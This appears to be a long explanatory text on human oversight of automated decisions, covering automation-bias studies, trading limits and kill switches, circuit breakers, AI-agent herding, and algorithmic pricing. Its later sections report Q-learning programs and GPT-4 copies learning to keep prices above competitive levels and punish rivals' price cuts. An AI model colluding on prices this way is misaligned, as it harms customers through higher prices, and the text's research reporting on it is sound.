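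Training doctors to use AI does not stop its errors from misleading them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases, with advice from ChatGPT, to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. One group could see correct advice on every case and scored 84.9%. The other group, whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases, scored 73.3%. The drop on those three cases was presumably about twice the overall gap, since the advice on the other three was correct.

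In *Automation Bias in AI-assisted Medical Decision-making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2025), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images. AI advice made the experts more accurate overall, although in about 7% of cases they changed a correct estimate after receiving wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

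These experts made their own estimate before they saw the AI's, which may be one reason the harm was small. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested whether this order matters, with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Answering first therefore protects reviewers from bad advice but also makes them ignore some good advice. It did not slow the radiologists down, so it may add little time where the reviewer has to examine the case anyway.

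In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong advice far more often when it came as a list of five possible diagnoses. A hospital therefore can't assume that doctors will catch as many errors with one screen design as they did with another.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

Review can also fail because people overrule correct outputs. Say a system handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer who catches 40% of the errors corrects 20 and leaves 30. If she also wrongly overrules 5% of the 950 correct outputs, she adds about 48 errors. About 78 cases are then wrong, compared with 50 without review.

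Let e be the system's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overrules. Review reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f, which rearranges to c/f > (1 − e)/e.

With an error rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 19, so she must be more than 19 times as likely to overrule a wrong output as a correct one. If she catches 40% of the errors, she can wrongly overrule at most about 2.1% of the correct outputs. If the system's error rate drops to 1%, that limit falls to 0.4%. The same reviewer would be useful with a worse system. If it got 200 cases wrong, she would correct 80 and introduce 40 new errors, leaving 160.

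The same calculation works for Dratsch and colleagues' figures. The suggestions were wrong for 30% of the 40 mammograms, so accepting every suggestion would have given an error rate of 30%. By the percentages in the table, the inexperienced radiologists got about 38% wrong, the moderately experienced 36% and the very experienced 29%. Only the very experienced group did better than accepting every suggestion, and only slightly, even though the suggestions were deliberately bad.

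Results from many experiments fit this pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved choosing between options. The combination tended to do better in tasks that involved creating something, such as text, but there were too few of these experiments to be sure.

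The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did better, it outperformed the combination by 0.54 standard deviations. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. People who know more about a task than an AI system does also seem to be better at judging when to trust the system.

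Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people with AI usually did better than people alone. Both findings can be true in the example of 1,000 cases. If the reviewer would have got 150 wrong by herself, the system has helped her, because only 78 are now wrong, but the system would have made fewer errors without her. A council that compares its error rate under PlanAssist with its officers' old rate could therefore report a real improvement without learning whether the officers' review reduces errors. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI systems have become much more accurate since then, so on many tasks reviewers now find it harder to improve on the system's decisions.

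The calculation counts all errors equally, but some often do more harm than others. In the example, the reviewer corrects 20 errors and adds 47.5, so review is worthwhile if missing one of the system's errors does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as overruling a correct decision. This is plausible when the system clears patients who may have cancer and overruling it only means another scan. It is much less clear for a loft extension, where a wrong refusal and a wrong approval both hurt somebody.

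An organisation can also have people review only the doubtful cases. Suppose a check for unusual inputs picks out 100 of the 1,000 cases, and these contain 30 of the 50 errors. The same reviewer would correct 12 of those errors and wrongly overrule 3.5 of the 70 correct outputs. That would leave about 42 errors, compared with 78 if the reviewer checked every case, for a tenth of the work. The Swedish MASAI trial similarly used software to decide which mammograms needed a second radiologist. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) concludes from an experiment with radiologists that, unless they can learn to use AI predictions better, it is usually best to give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist, and rarely to both. Selective review depends on the check that sorts the cases, because nobody will look at the errors it misses.

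### Whether a rule that requires review protects anyone

Many laws and policies nevertheless require a person to oversee the machine. Ben Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and found that they assume people can do this oversight, although the evidence suggests that they mostly can't. He also found that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems, because having a reviewer makes the systems seem safe. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the reviewer, who had little chance of preventing it.

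Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a decision at all, and to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, before adopting it. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and decide whether to approve it. For PlanAssist, the 58% and 70% figures would not be enough, and the ministry would have to publish how often officers catch the tool's errors before offering it to every council.

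People may catch more of a system's errors in real jobs than in experiments. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied an American child-welfare hotline where a fault made the software show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had information that did not depend on the score. A planning officer has similar information if she visits the site, but not if she only reads the summary on her screen.

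The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) also object, in *Humans in the Loop*, to judging reviewers only by the errors they correct. They list other roles a person may have, such as treating the people affected with dignity, taking responsibility, or slowing a process down. An applicant may want a planning officer to hear her case even if a machine would decide it equally well. Crootof, Kaminski and Price agree with Green that simply adding a person is bad policy, and they want lawmakers to specify what the person is there to do. Specifying the role helps because someone who listens to applicants needs different powers and a different workload from someone who looks for mistakes.

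Errors are also harder to count in planning, because two competent officers may disagree about whether an extension spoils a street without either being wrong in the way that a radiologist who misses a tumour is. But many of the mistakes PlanAssist could make are plain ones, such as a missed conservation area, a drawing that the applicant has since replaced, or an objection missing from the summary. Green's demand for evidence is reasonable at least for these, and the 15 councils in the trial could meet it easily. They could take 450 old applications that experienced officers agree on, plant one clear mistake in each of 50 of the draft reports, and give officers in each council 30 drafts without telling them which ones contain a mistake. If officers caught 40% of the mistakes and wrongly overruled 5% of the sound drafts, the margins of error would be about 14 and 2 percentage points, which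 is precise enough to show whether the review is close to useless.

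## Setting limits and stops for trading too fast to review

Planning officers have weeks to review PlanAssist's drafts, but a trading program can complete a trade and send the next order before a person notices the first order. The firm therefore has to set the program's limits in advance and have software enforce them.

Suppose a program in New Jersey trades shares according to the price of a futures contract near Chicago. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now, and futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, often move before the shares do. When the futures price drops, the program issues an order to sell 50,000 shares. A second program, the router, splits this "parent" order into small "child" orders and picks an exchange for each. The child orders pass through the firm's checks to the exchange, which matches them with buyers.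 *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) gives coordinates for the two exchanges' computers that put them about 1,180 km apart. Light covers that distance in just under 4 thousandths of a second. A person takes about a quarter of a second to react to something on a screen, and much longer to judge whether a sale makes sense.

Firms and exchanges therefore build in several layers of control. The thresholds in the last two rows are the American ones.

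| Control | Who runs it | What sets it off | What it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order checks | The firm | An order that is too large or priced too far from the market | That order |
| Position and loss limits | The firm | Total holdings or losses above a set amount | New orders from a desk or the whole firm |
| Kill switch | The firm | A person, or an automatic alert | Everything one system or firm is doing |
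| Single-share pause | The exchanges | For most shares above $3, a price 5% or 10% away from its recent average for 15 seconds | That share, for five minutes |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | The exchanges | A fall in the S&P 500 of 7%, 13% or 20% since the previous close | All shares, for at least 15 minutes or the rest of the day |

### Checks inside the firm

EU law requires firms that trade by algorithm to check every order before it reaches the exchange. ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, lists five kinds of check in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, published in February 2026. They limit an order's price, its value, the number of shares in it, the number of messages the firm sends, and how many times a strategy can repeat itself automatically. The law doesn't give figures for these limits, so each firm sets its own based on what it trades and how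 much risk it accepts, and must document its reasons. The briefing explains these binding rules but is not itself binding.

ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, from soft blocks, which show a warning the trader can dismiss. It began reviewing these controls after a crash in Nordic share prices in May 2022. A Citigroup trader in London had meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. The bank's hard blocks stopped $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm, which sold about $1.4 billion in slices before the trader cancelled the order. The trader had been able to dismiss the on-screen warning without reading all of it.

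Each slice of such an order, or child order, may be an ordinary size, so ESMA expects firms to apply their limits to the parent order as well as to each child order, and to check that the child orders don't add up to more than the parent. These rules still apply when a trader approves each order, because it counts as algorithmic trading if software chose the price, size or timing.

AI makes the limits harder to set. ESMA notes that some firms use neural networks or generative AI to produce a trading signal, which a conventional algorithm then turns into orders, often without anyone intervening. It wants firms to account for the full range of possible signals when they set limits. It also suggests retesting after a model is retrained, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large change that nobody has tested.

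Order checks cover a single order or a short run of orders, so firms also need limits on their total position and losses. The US market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to block orders that would take the broker or a customer past a set credit or capital threshold. The broker's chief executive has to certify every year that the controls comply.

A kill switch is the last control inside the firm. ESMA expects both the trader and an independent risk team to watch algorithms in real time and to have the power to cancel orders or withdraw from the market. If the algorithm came from a supplier, the firm must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. A kill switch is only useful if the firm has decided beforehand who may use it and when.

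### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American shares, had none of these controls where it needed them. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs what happened.

The trouble began with an old function in Knight's router called Power Peg. It sent out child orders until a counter showed that they had filled the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the router and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. From then on, Power Peg would send orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

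In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work.

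At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't review them.

When trading started, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag activated Power Peg. Over the next 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight had bought $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares short, which it did not own and would have to buy back.

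Senior staff saw a large position building soon after the market opened. But their monitoring screen didn't show the limits or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

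Knight eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10.2 million a minute over 45 minutes. At that rate, a $10 million loss limit that automatically blocked new orders would have taken effect after about a minute and saved about $450 million. The limit would probably have taken longer to trip, because some of the loss may have come only when Knight got rid of the shares. Even a stop after ten minutes would have cut the loss to roughly $100 million.

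A position limit would have worked faster. Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but nothing connected it to the router. Adding purchases and short sales together, the position grew by an average of almost $2.5 million a second. An automatic block at $2 million would have stopped the router in about a second, and Knight would have lost about $140,000 at the same rate of loss. Counting purchases and short sales together matters because subtracting one from the other would have made the final position look like only $350 million.

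Power Peg was ordinary code that a programmer could read, so Knight did not face the opacity of a neural network. Knight's technicians could have stopped the router without understanding the fault, but they tried to correct it first and made it worse.

The market access rule was already in force but did not prevent any of this. In 2011, Knight's staff listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended, and concluded that the firm complied. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight later paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

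### Pauses on the exchange

A firm sets its limits without knowing what other firms' programs are about to do, so exchanges also have their own stops. American exchanges calculate a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 5% either way for the largest companies and many heavily traded funds, and 10% for most other shares. Shares priced at $3 or less have wider bands, and the 5% bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day. The LULD Operating Committee, which runs this system, gives the example in its *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) of a large company's share with an average price of $25, which can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. If the best offer to sell falls to $23.75, or the best bid rises to $26.25, traders have 15 seconds to fill or cancel the orders at that price. Otherwise the exchanges pause trading in the share for five minutes.

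Shares reached this 15-second stage 97,195 times in 2025, and 10,763 pauses followed, about 43 per trading day. In roughly eight cases out of nine, the 15 seconds were enough to avoid a pause.

Because the average moves with the price, the bands catch sudden falls but can miss slow ones. If a large company's share falls steadily by 1.5% a minute, with trades spread evenly, its price stays a little under 4% below its five-minute average. The exchanges update the average only when it has moved by at least 1%, which can widen the gap to nearly 5% at most. The share could therefore lose 14% in ten minutes without triggering a pause.

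Market-wide circuit breakers measure the S&P 500 against the previous day's close, so a slow fall counts in full if it affects the whole market. Under the rules in NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), falls of 7% and 13% each halt all share trading for at least 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, and not after 3:25 p.m. In the EU, trading venues set their own thresholds.

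Neither kind of American stop applies overnight. The single-share bands apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m., and in May 2026 the LULD Operating Committee was still working on bands for overnight trading. A program that trades around the clock therefore depends more on its owner's limits at night, when fewer people are likely to be watching it.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The American single-share pauses were a response to the afternoon of May 6, 2010, when prices collapsed and recovered within about 20 minutes. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates futures markets.

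Share prices had already fallen that day because of worries about Greek debt, and traders were withdrawing from the E-Mini, the main futures contract on the S&P 500. Buy orders waiting there had dropped from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30. At 2:32 a fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth $4.1 billion to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. The program finished the sale in 20 minutes. The company's last sale of this kind, which used a mix of manual trading and several algorithms, had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

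High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought the first contracts. Together they rarely hold more than three or four thousand, so at 2:41 they began to sell. With few other buyers left, their programs traded contracts back and forth with each other. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts and kept only about 200.

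Those trades were 49% of the total, so about 55,000 contracts changed hands in those 14 seconds. At 9% of volume, the selling program could therefore have sold nearly 5,000 more contracts in response, when buyers were waiting for fewer than 1,050. Its designers had used volume to measure how much the market could absorb, which works on a normal day. That day, the traders raised the volume by trying to get rid of contracts, and the program responded by selling faster.

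At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds, after the price had fallen more than 5% in four and a half minutes. Five seconds is far too short for people to confer but a long time for a trading program, and new buy orders arrived during the pause. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

Individual shares kept falling after the futures had recovered. Many firms that normally offer to buy and sell shares had built automatic pauses into their systems, and the sudden drop triggered them. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, whether exchanges would cancel trades, and whether something terrible had happened that they had not yet heard about. Some firms resumed cautiously, but a significant number withdrew altogether. Accenture's shares traded at $39.98 at 2:46, sold for one cent at 2:49 and were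 back at $39.51 by 2:50 (Fox and colleagues, 2015, quoted in Aldrich and colleagues).

Shares could trade at one cent because exchanges required some firms to keep an offer open at all times, and firms that didn't want to trade had placed offers at absurd prices. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at least 60% away from the 2:40 price.

Each firm had good reason to pause, but together the pauses removed most of the buyers. Today's price bands on individual shares would have prevented the one-cent trades. Today's 7% circuit breaker would probably have halted the whole market too, since indices already down more than 4% fell another 5–6%.

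Researchers still disagree about the cause. The data firm Nanex, cited in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), found that the fund's program never sold by accepting other traders' bids, and that it made most of its sales after the price had hit bottom. This timing matches the regulators' figures, which show that the program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45. It sold the rest while prices were recovering, so a large sale was not enough to cause a crash by itself. The earlier sales probably drove prices down because so few buyers were left.

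In 2015 the US government also blamed spoofing by Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. Spoofing means placing orders with no intention of trading, in order to mislead others. Aldrich and colleagues found it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders caused the crash, because they were too far from the current price, and imbalances among such distant orders had almost no relationship with later price moves. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported that Sarao received a year of home detention that year, after the court heard that his cooperation had been extraordinary.

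Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* points to the role of arbitrageurs, who buy in one market and sell in another when prices differ. Their trades normally spread a large sale across many markets, and if they stop, the seller has to rely on the buyers in one market. INSEAD Knowledge reports that prices had diverged across exchanges just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first were the first to crash.

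Even the five-second pause may deserve less credit for the recovery than it usually gets. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund arrived increasingly late as prices fell. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have come back because they could now tell which prices were old. Aldrich and colleagues call this explanation preliminary and leave open the possibility that the recovery also needed the pause.

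### When stopping makes things worse

Stopping new orders does not get rid of existing positions. Suppose a firm buys $10 million of futures and plans to sell $10 million of shares immediately afterwards, so that a fall in the market costs it almost nothing overall. If a kill switch or a pause blocks the second trade and the market falls 3%, the firm loses $300,000 on the futures. A firm therefore needs a plan for closing positions after a stop, and people who can carry it out by hand.

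Pausing trading in some securities can also make others hard to price. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading in individual securities more than 1,200 times, mostly in funds that hold baskets of shares. When some of the shares a fund held were not trading, traders who would normally have corrected the fund's price couldn't be sure what it was worth or hedge a purchase of it.

The best-known failure of a circuit breaker happened in China. From January 2016, a 5% move in an index of 300 large companies halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The index hit both limits on 4 January, the first day under the new rules. On 7 January it fell 5% within a quarter of an hour of the opening. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7% within a minute or two, and the market closed less than half an hour after it opened. The authorities suspended the breaker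 that evening.

The usual explanation is that investors hurried to sell before the second stop trapped them. Those who would otherwise have waited had a reason to sell at once, and each sale pushed the market closer to the 7% threshold. The speed of the second fall fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because investors were also worried about China's currency and economy. The two thresholds were certainly too close together for such a volatile market; the first two American thresholds are six percentage points apart.

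In March 2020, the American 7% circuit breaker halted trading on four days, and the market never fell 13%, the next threshold. On two of those days, the market still closed well below the level at which trading had stopped. A pause gives people time to check prices and find buyers, but prices can still fall afterwards if investors have good reason to sell.

### Stops for faulty AI

These controls were designed for programs that follow fixed strategies, and regulators are now asking whether they will be enough for AI agents. In her June 2026 speech, Breeden argued that existing rules were not written for autonomous agents, and that people could not realistically approve everything agents do. Trading firms use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but she warned that this could change quickly. Regulators would then have to ask both whether each firm uses its models well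 and whether the financial system as a whole can observe and contain what agents do.

She raised the possibility of a guardrail, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Another possibility was to build public policy goals into agents' objectives. She presented both as research questions, alongside the Bank's work with other central banks on simulating how agents herd, and did not propose a design.

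Existing circuit breakers stop trading when prices fall far enough, whatever the cause. A stop aimed at AI would be useful if it acted earlier or let other traders continue, but it would need a trigger other than price. Regulators might look for many AI agents selling at once, but people also do that on bad news. Regulators would also need to know which orders depend on which models. ESMA wants supervisors to be able to trace trading behaviour to a particular strategy. That may not reveal that ten firms' strategies rely on signals from the same AI model, especially if a conventional algorithm sends the orders.

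Stopping only the agents could repeat the second half of the flash crash. If agents supply most of the offers to buy, switching them off removes the buyers when sellers need them most. Stopping everyone avoids that problem but leaves investors who have done nothing wrong unable to trade. Shares, futures and currencies also trade in many countries under different regulators, so somebody would need the authority to halt all those markets within seconds. Otherwise, the agents could keep selling wherever trading was still open.

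Restarting may be the hardest part. If a learned model caused a crash and nobody could explain why, a regulator would have to decide whether to let it trade again based on new tests alone.

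## Checking what separate trading and pricing systems do together

A firm's tests and limits cover only its own systems, and a circuit breaker acts only after prices have moved. Neither shows in advance whether systems that each work as intended will cause harm when they interact. According to Business Quarter, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in November 2026 that AI agents could speed up withdrawals of deposits and investments even if every agent pursued the objective its owner gave it.

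The two kinds of joint harm that researchers have studied most are herding, in which systems all react alike to one signal, and algorithmic collusion, in which systems hold prices above the competitive level, whether or not their owners agreed to it. Firms have some reason to prevent herding, because they often lose money from it, but little reason to look for collusion, because it is profitable.

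### How a hundred systems can act like two

Suppose 100 funds each have a program that trades the same share, and each program's net purchases vary from day to day with a standard deviation of £10 million. If the programs decide independently, most of their buying and selling cancels out. The more closely they are correlated, the less cancels. For N systems that each have variance σ², with a correlation of r between every pair, the variance of their average action is

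σ² × [1/N + (1 − 1/N) × r].

| Correlation (r) | Variance of the average, as a share of one program's | Standard deviation of the total traded | Independent programs with the same variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | £100 million | 100 |
| 0.1 | 11% | £330 million | 9 |
| 0.5 | 50% | £711 million | 2 |
| 1 | 100% | £1 billion | 1 |

Adding more firms hardly helps. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average is still about 50% of a single program's, even with 10,000 programs. A fund also can't discover the correlation by testing its own program, because that program's trading has a standard deviation of £10 million in every row of the table.

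The correlation can also change, because the programs may follow different signals on a calm day but all respond to the same falling price in a crash. Hall (2024) points out in *Monsters in the deep?* that similar loss limits can also make firms sell together.

### Why central banks expect more herding

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Financial Policy Committee, suspects that a market run entirely by AI would be less varied than today's, though he accepts that it could be just as varied. Human traders can't take in everything, so they focus on different information and make different mistakes. Once firms agree on the best way to build a model, and the model can process all the available data, no firm has a financial reason to pay for a different one. Hall compares this with the 1990s, when banks and funds hired mathematicians to copy the methods of the hedge fund LTCM, which nearly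 collapsed in 1998.

Hall is also concerned about programs that profit by predicting other traders' orders. Such a program might learn that it makes the most money in unstable markets, and so learn to make a shock worse. Its owner might see no sign of this until a shock came. Hall presented all of this as a thought experiment. In October 2025 he told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026 he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

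Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, gave a similar warning the same month. He said that traders who rely on a few AI models trained on overlapping data may react to news in similar ways, and that a shared flaw or manipulated input could then disrupt the whole market. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that he also described agents that move customers' deposits when they detect a better interest rate or signs of trouble at a bank. These agents are convenient for individual customers, but a million of them reacting to the same rumour could empty a bank before its staff had time to discuss it.

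Barr's and Hall's warnings are mainly about what would happen if trading firms switched to more similar and more autonomous systems. Barr said traders did not yet widely use generative AI for autonomous trading. In 2024 Hall cited a Dutch survey which found that trading firms used machine learning widely, but mostly in simple forms such as linear regression.

### An experiment with AI investors

In the ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), Kartik Anand and three other economists report their test of how AI investors would behave in a run on a mutual fund. Each AI agent holds shares in the fund and decides separately whether to redeem them for cash. Redeeming gives a small but certain return, while an investor who stays may get nothing if the fund fails.

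Whether an investor should stay in the fund or leave depends on the economy. If the economy is weak enough, the fund fails whatever the investors do, and if it is strong enough, the fund survives even if they all leave. In between, each investor should do what the others do.

Some of the agents used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. A Q-learner keeps a score for each action. In a simple one-step decision, each time it tries an action, it updates the score:

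new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × payoff,

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the latest result counts. The other agents were large language models, which read a description of the situation and reasoned about what to do.

The Q-learners all redeemed, even when the economy was strong enough for the fund to survive without them. Anand and colleagues explain this by the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Suppose redeeming always pays 1, while staying pays 2 nine times in ten and otherwise nothing, for an average of 1.8. If α is 0.5 and the learner's score for staying is 1.8, one failure cuts it to 0.9. The learner then redeems, and the low score can be corrected only if it happens to try staying again.

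The language models never redeemed when the economy was strong. In the middle range, identical models with identical instructions disagreed about what the others would do, so some redeemed and some stayed. Theory gives no single answer in that range, so *Ex Machina*, the longer paper on the experiment, treats the split as a sign that the models had understood the problem. The evidence for their beliefs comes from their written reasoning, which another language model classified. Such reasoning can be a poor guide to why a model acted, but here it fits the behaviour, since more of the models expected others to stay as the economy improved, and fewer redeemed.

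When the economists gave each language model its own slightly inaccurate information about the economy, the models' beliefs became more alike and they took the same action. The Q-learners did not respond to this information. The economists present giving such information as a remedy for the language models' unpredictability. They may be right, but it also makes the models' actions more correlated, which helps if they all stay and hurts if they all leave.

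The game is much simpler than a real market, and investors in real funds would not use such basic learners. But it shows why testing agents one at a time is not enough. An investor that leaves after a bad experience looks cautious when tested alone, and the damage appears only when all the investors do the same.

The Bank of England is now working on more realistic simulations. In a letter reported in Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), deputy governor Breeden rejected a parliamentary committee's criticism that the Bank was waiting to see what happened. She told the committee that the Bank's tests would focus on herding that could amplify selloffs. In June, the Bank, the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched a joint simulation. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), language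 models will act as portfolio managers in an artificial market, alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to learn what makes the models' decisions more or less correlated. The simulation could separate the effect of sharing a model from the effect of sharing news, which is rarely possible with real market data.

### How pricing programs learn to keep prices high

A shop's best price today depends partly on how its rivals will respond tomorrow. When Q-learning sets prices, its score therefore has to include future profits:

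Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)].

Here Q(s, a) is the score for charging price a in situation s, π is the profit the program has just made, and s′ is the new situation. The last term is the best score available in s′, multiplied by δ, a number just below 1 that makes later profits count slightly less. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and the current score is 6.00. If the program earns 0.30 and the best score in the new situation is 6.20, the updated score is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 6.20) = 6.03.

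Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two such programs compete in a simulated market. Each could choose from 15 prices and remembered only the two prices charged in the previous round. Each program therefore kept a score for every price in each of 225 possible situations, or 3,375 scores in total. At first the programs chose prices at random. Over time they did so less often and instead charged the price with the highest score for the current situation. They could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

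To measure the outcome, Calvano and colleagues compared average profit, π̄, with what the firms would earn under ordinary competition, π_N, and what they would earn as a joint monopoly, π_M:

Δ = (π̄ − π_N) ÷ (π_M − π_N).

A Δ of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. In the main example, each firm would earn about 0.223 per period under competition and 0.337 as part of a monopoly. The programs reached a Δ of about 0.85, which corresponds to a profit of 0.320. Δ fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

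Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and over the next few periods both prices rose back to roughly their starting level. This response makes undercutting unprofitable. A firm that undercut a rival charging the full monopoly price would gain about 0.075 in that period, but would lose 0.114 from a single period of competitive prices afterwards. The programs had learned to punish price cuts without anyone writing a rule for it, and what they learned existed only as a pattern among thousands of scores.

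### Whether real systems could learn this

The learning takes a long time because the program must try each price in each situation repeatedly while its rival is also changing. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) puts it at about a million periods, and each period must be long enough for customers to react to the new price. A shop that changed prices hourly would need about 114 years.

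One reply is that a firm could train the program in a simulation before using it, though the simulation would have to resemble the firm's actual rivals. Faster methods also exist. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* mentions a reduction to about 50,000 periods, which is still nearly six years of hourly prices. It also studies a method that learns a smooth function instead of a separate score for each price, so the program can apply some of what it learns about charging £1.50 to charging £1.51. The objection is also weaker in financial markets, where a program that made one decision a second would make a million decisions in about 43 trading days.

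Some economists doubt that the simulated programs are colluding. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes the distinction Calvano and colleagues later drew between genuine collusion, in which the threat of punishment keeps prices high, and spurious collusion, in which the programs fail to discover that a lower price would earn them more. Abada and Lambin (2023) attributed high prices to programs not exploring enough. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, show that programs that don't remember past prices should eventually return to competition if they explore enough, but that this can take extraordinarily long when they weight future profits heavily.

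Whether a program has missed a profitable price cut or learned to punish rivals that cut prices matters little to customers while prices stay high, but it affects the regulator's remedy. Making the program try more prices could fix the first problem but might not fix the second. Prices can also be high for other reasons. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) argues that prices can exceed the competitive level without threats, so a regulator who looks only for punishment will miss some cases.

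It also matters whether firms use such programs. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that most experiments use Q-learning, although there is no evidence that it is particularly common in real pricing. Programs of different kinds may not cooperate. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes a test in which a faster learner exploited a slower one.

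Language models don't need the long learning period. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had copies of GPT-4 set prices in a market like Calvano's. Each copy read the recent prices and profits, wrote notes for itself and chose its next price. They reached prices well above the competitive level within 300 periods, which is less than two weeks if prices change hourly. The copies charged less when the prompt said that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, although both versions of the prompt told them to maximise long-run profit. An owner could therefore unknowingly cause higher prices with an innocent-looking sentence in the prompt. Anyone can repeat the test with newer models.

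### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had bought the software, so they counted a station as an adopter if it suddenly began to change prices more often and respond to rivals faster.

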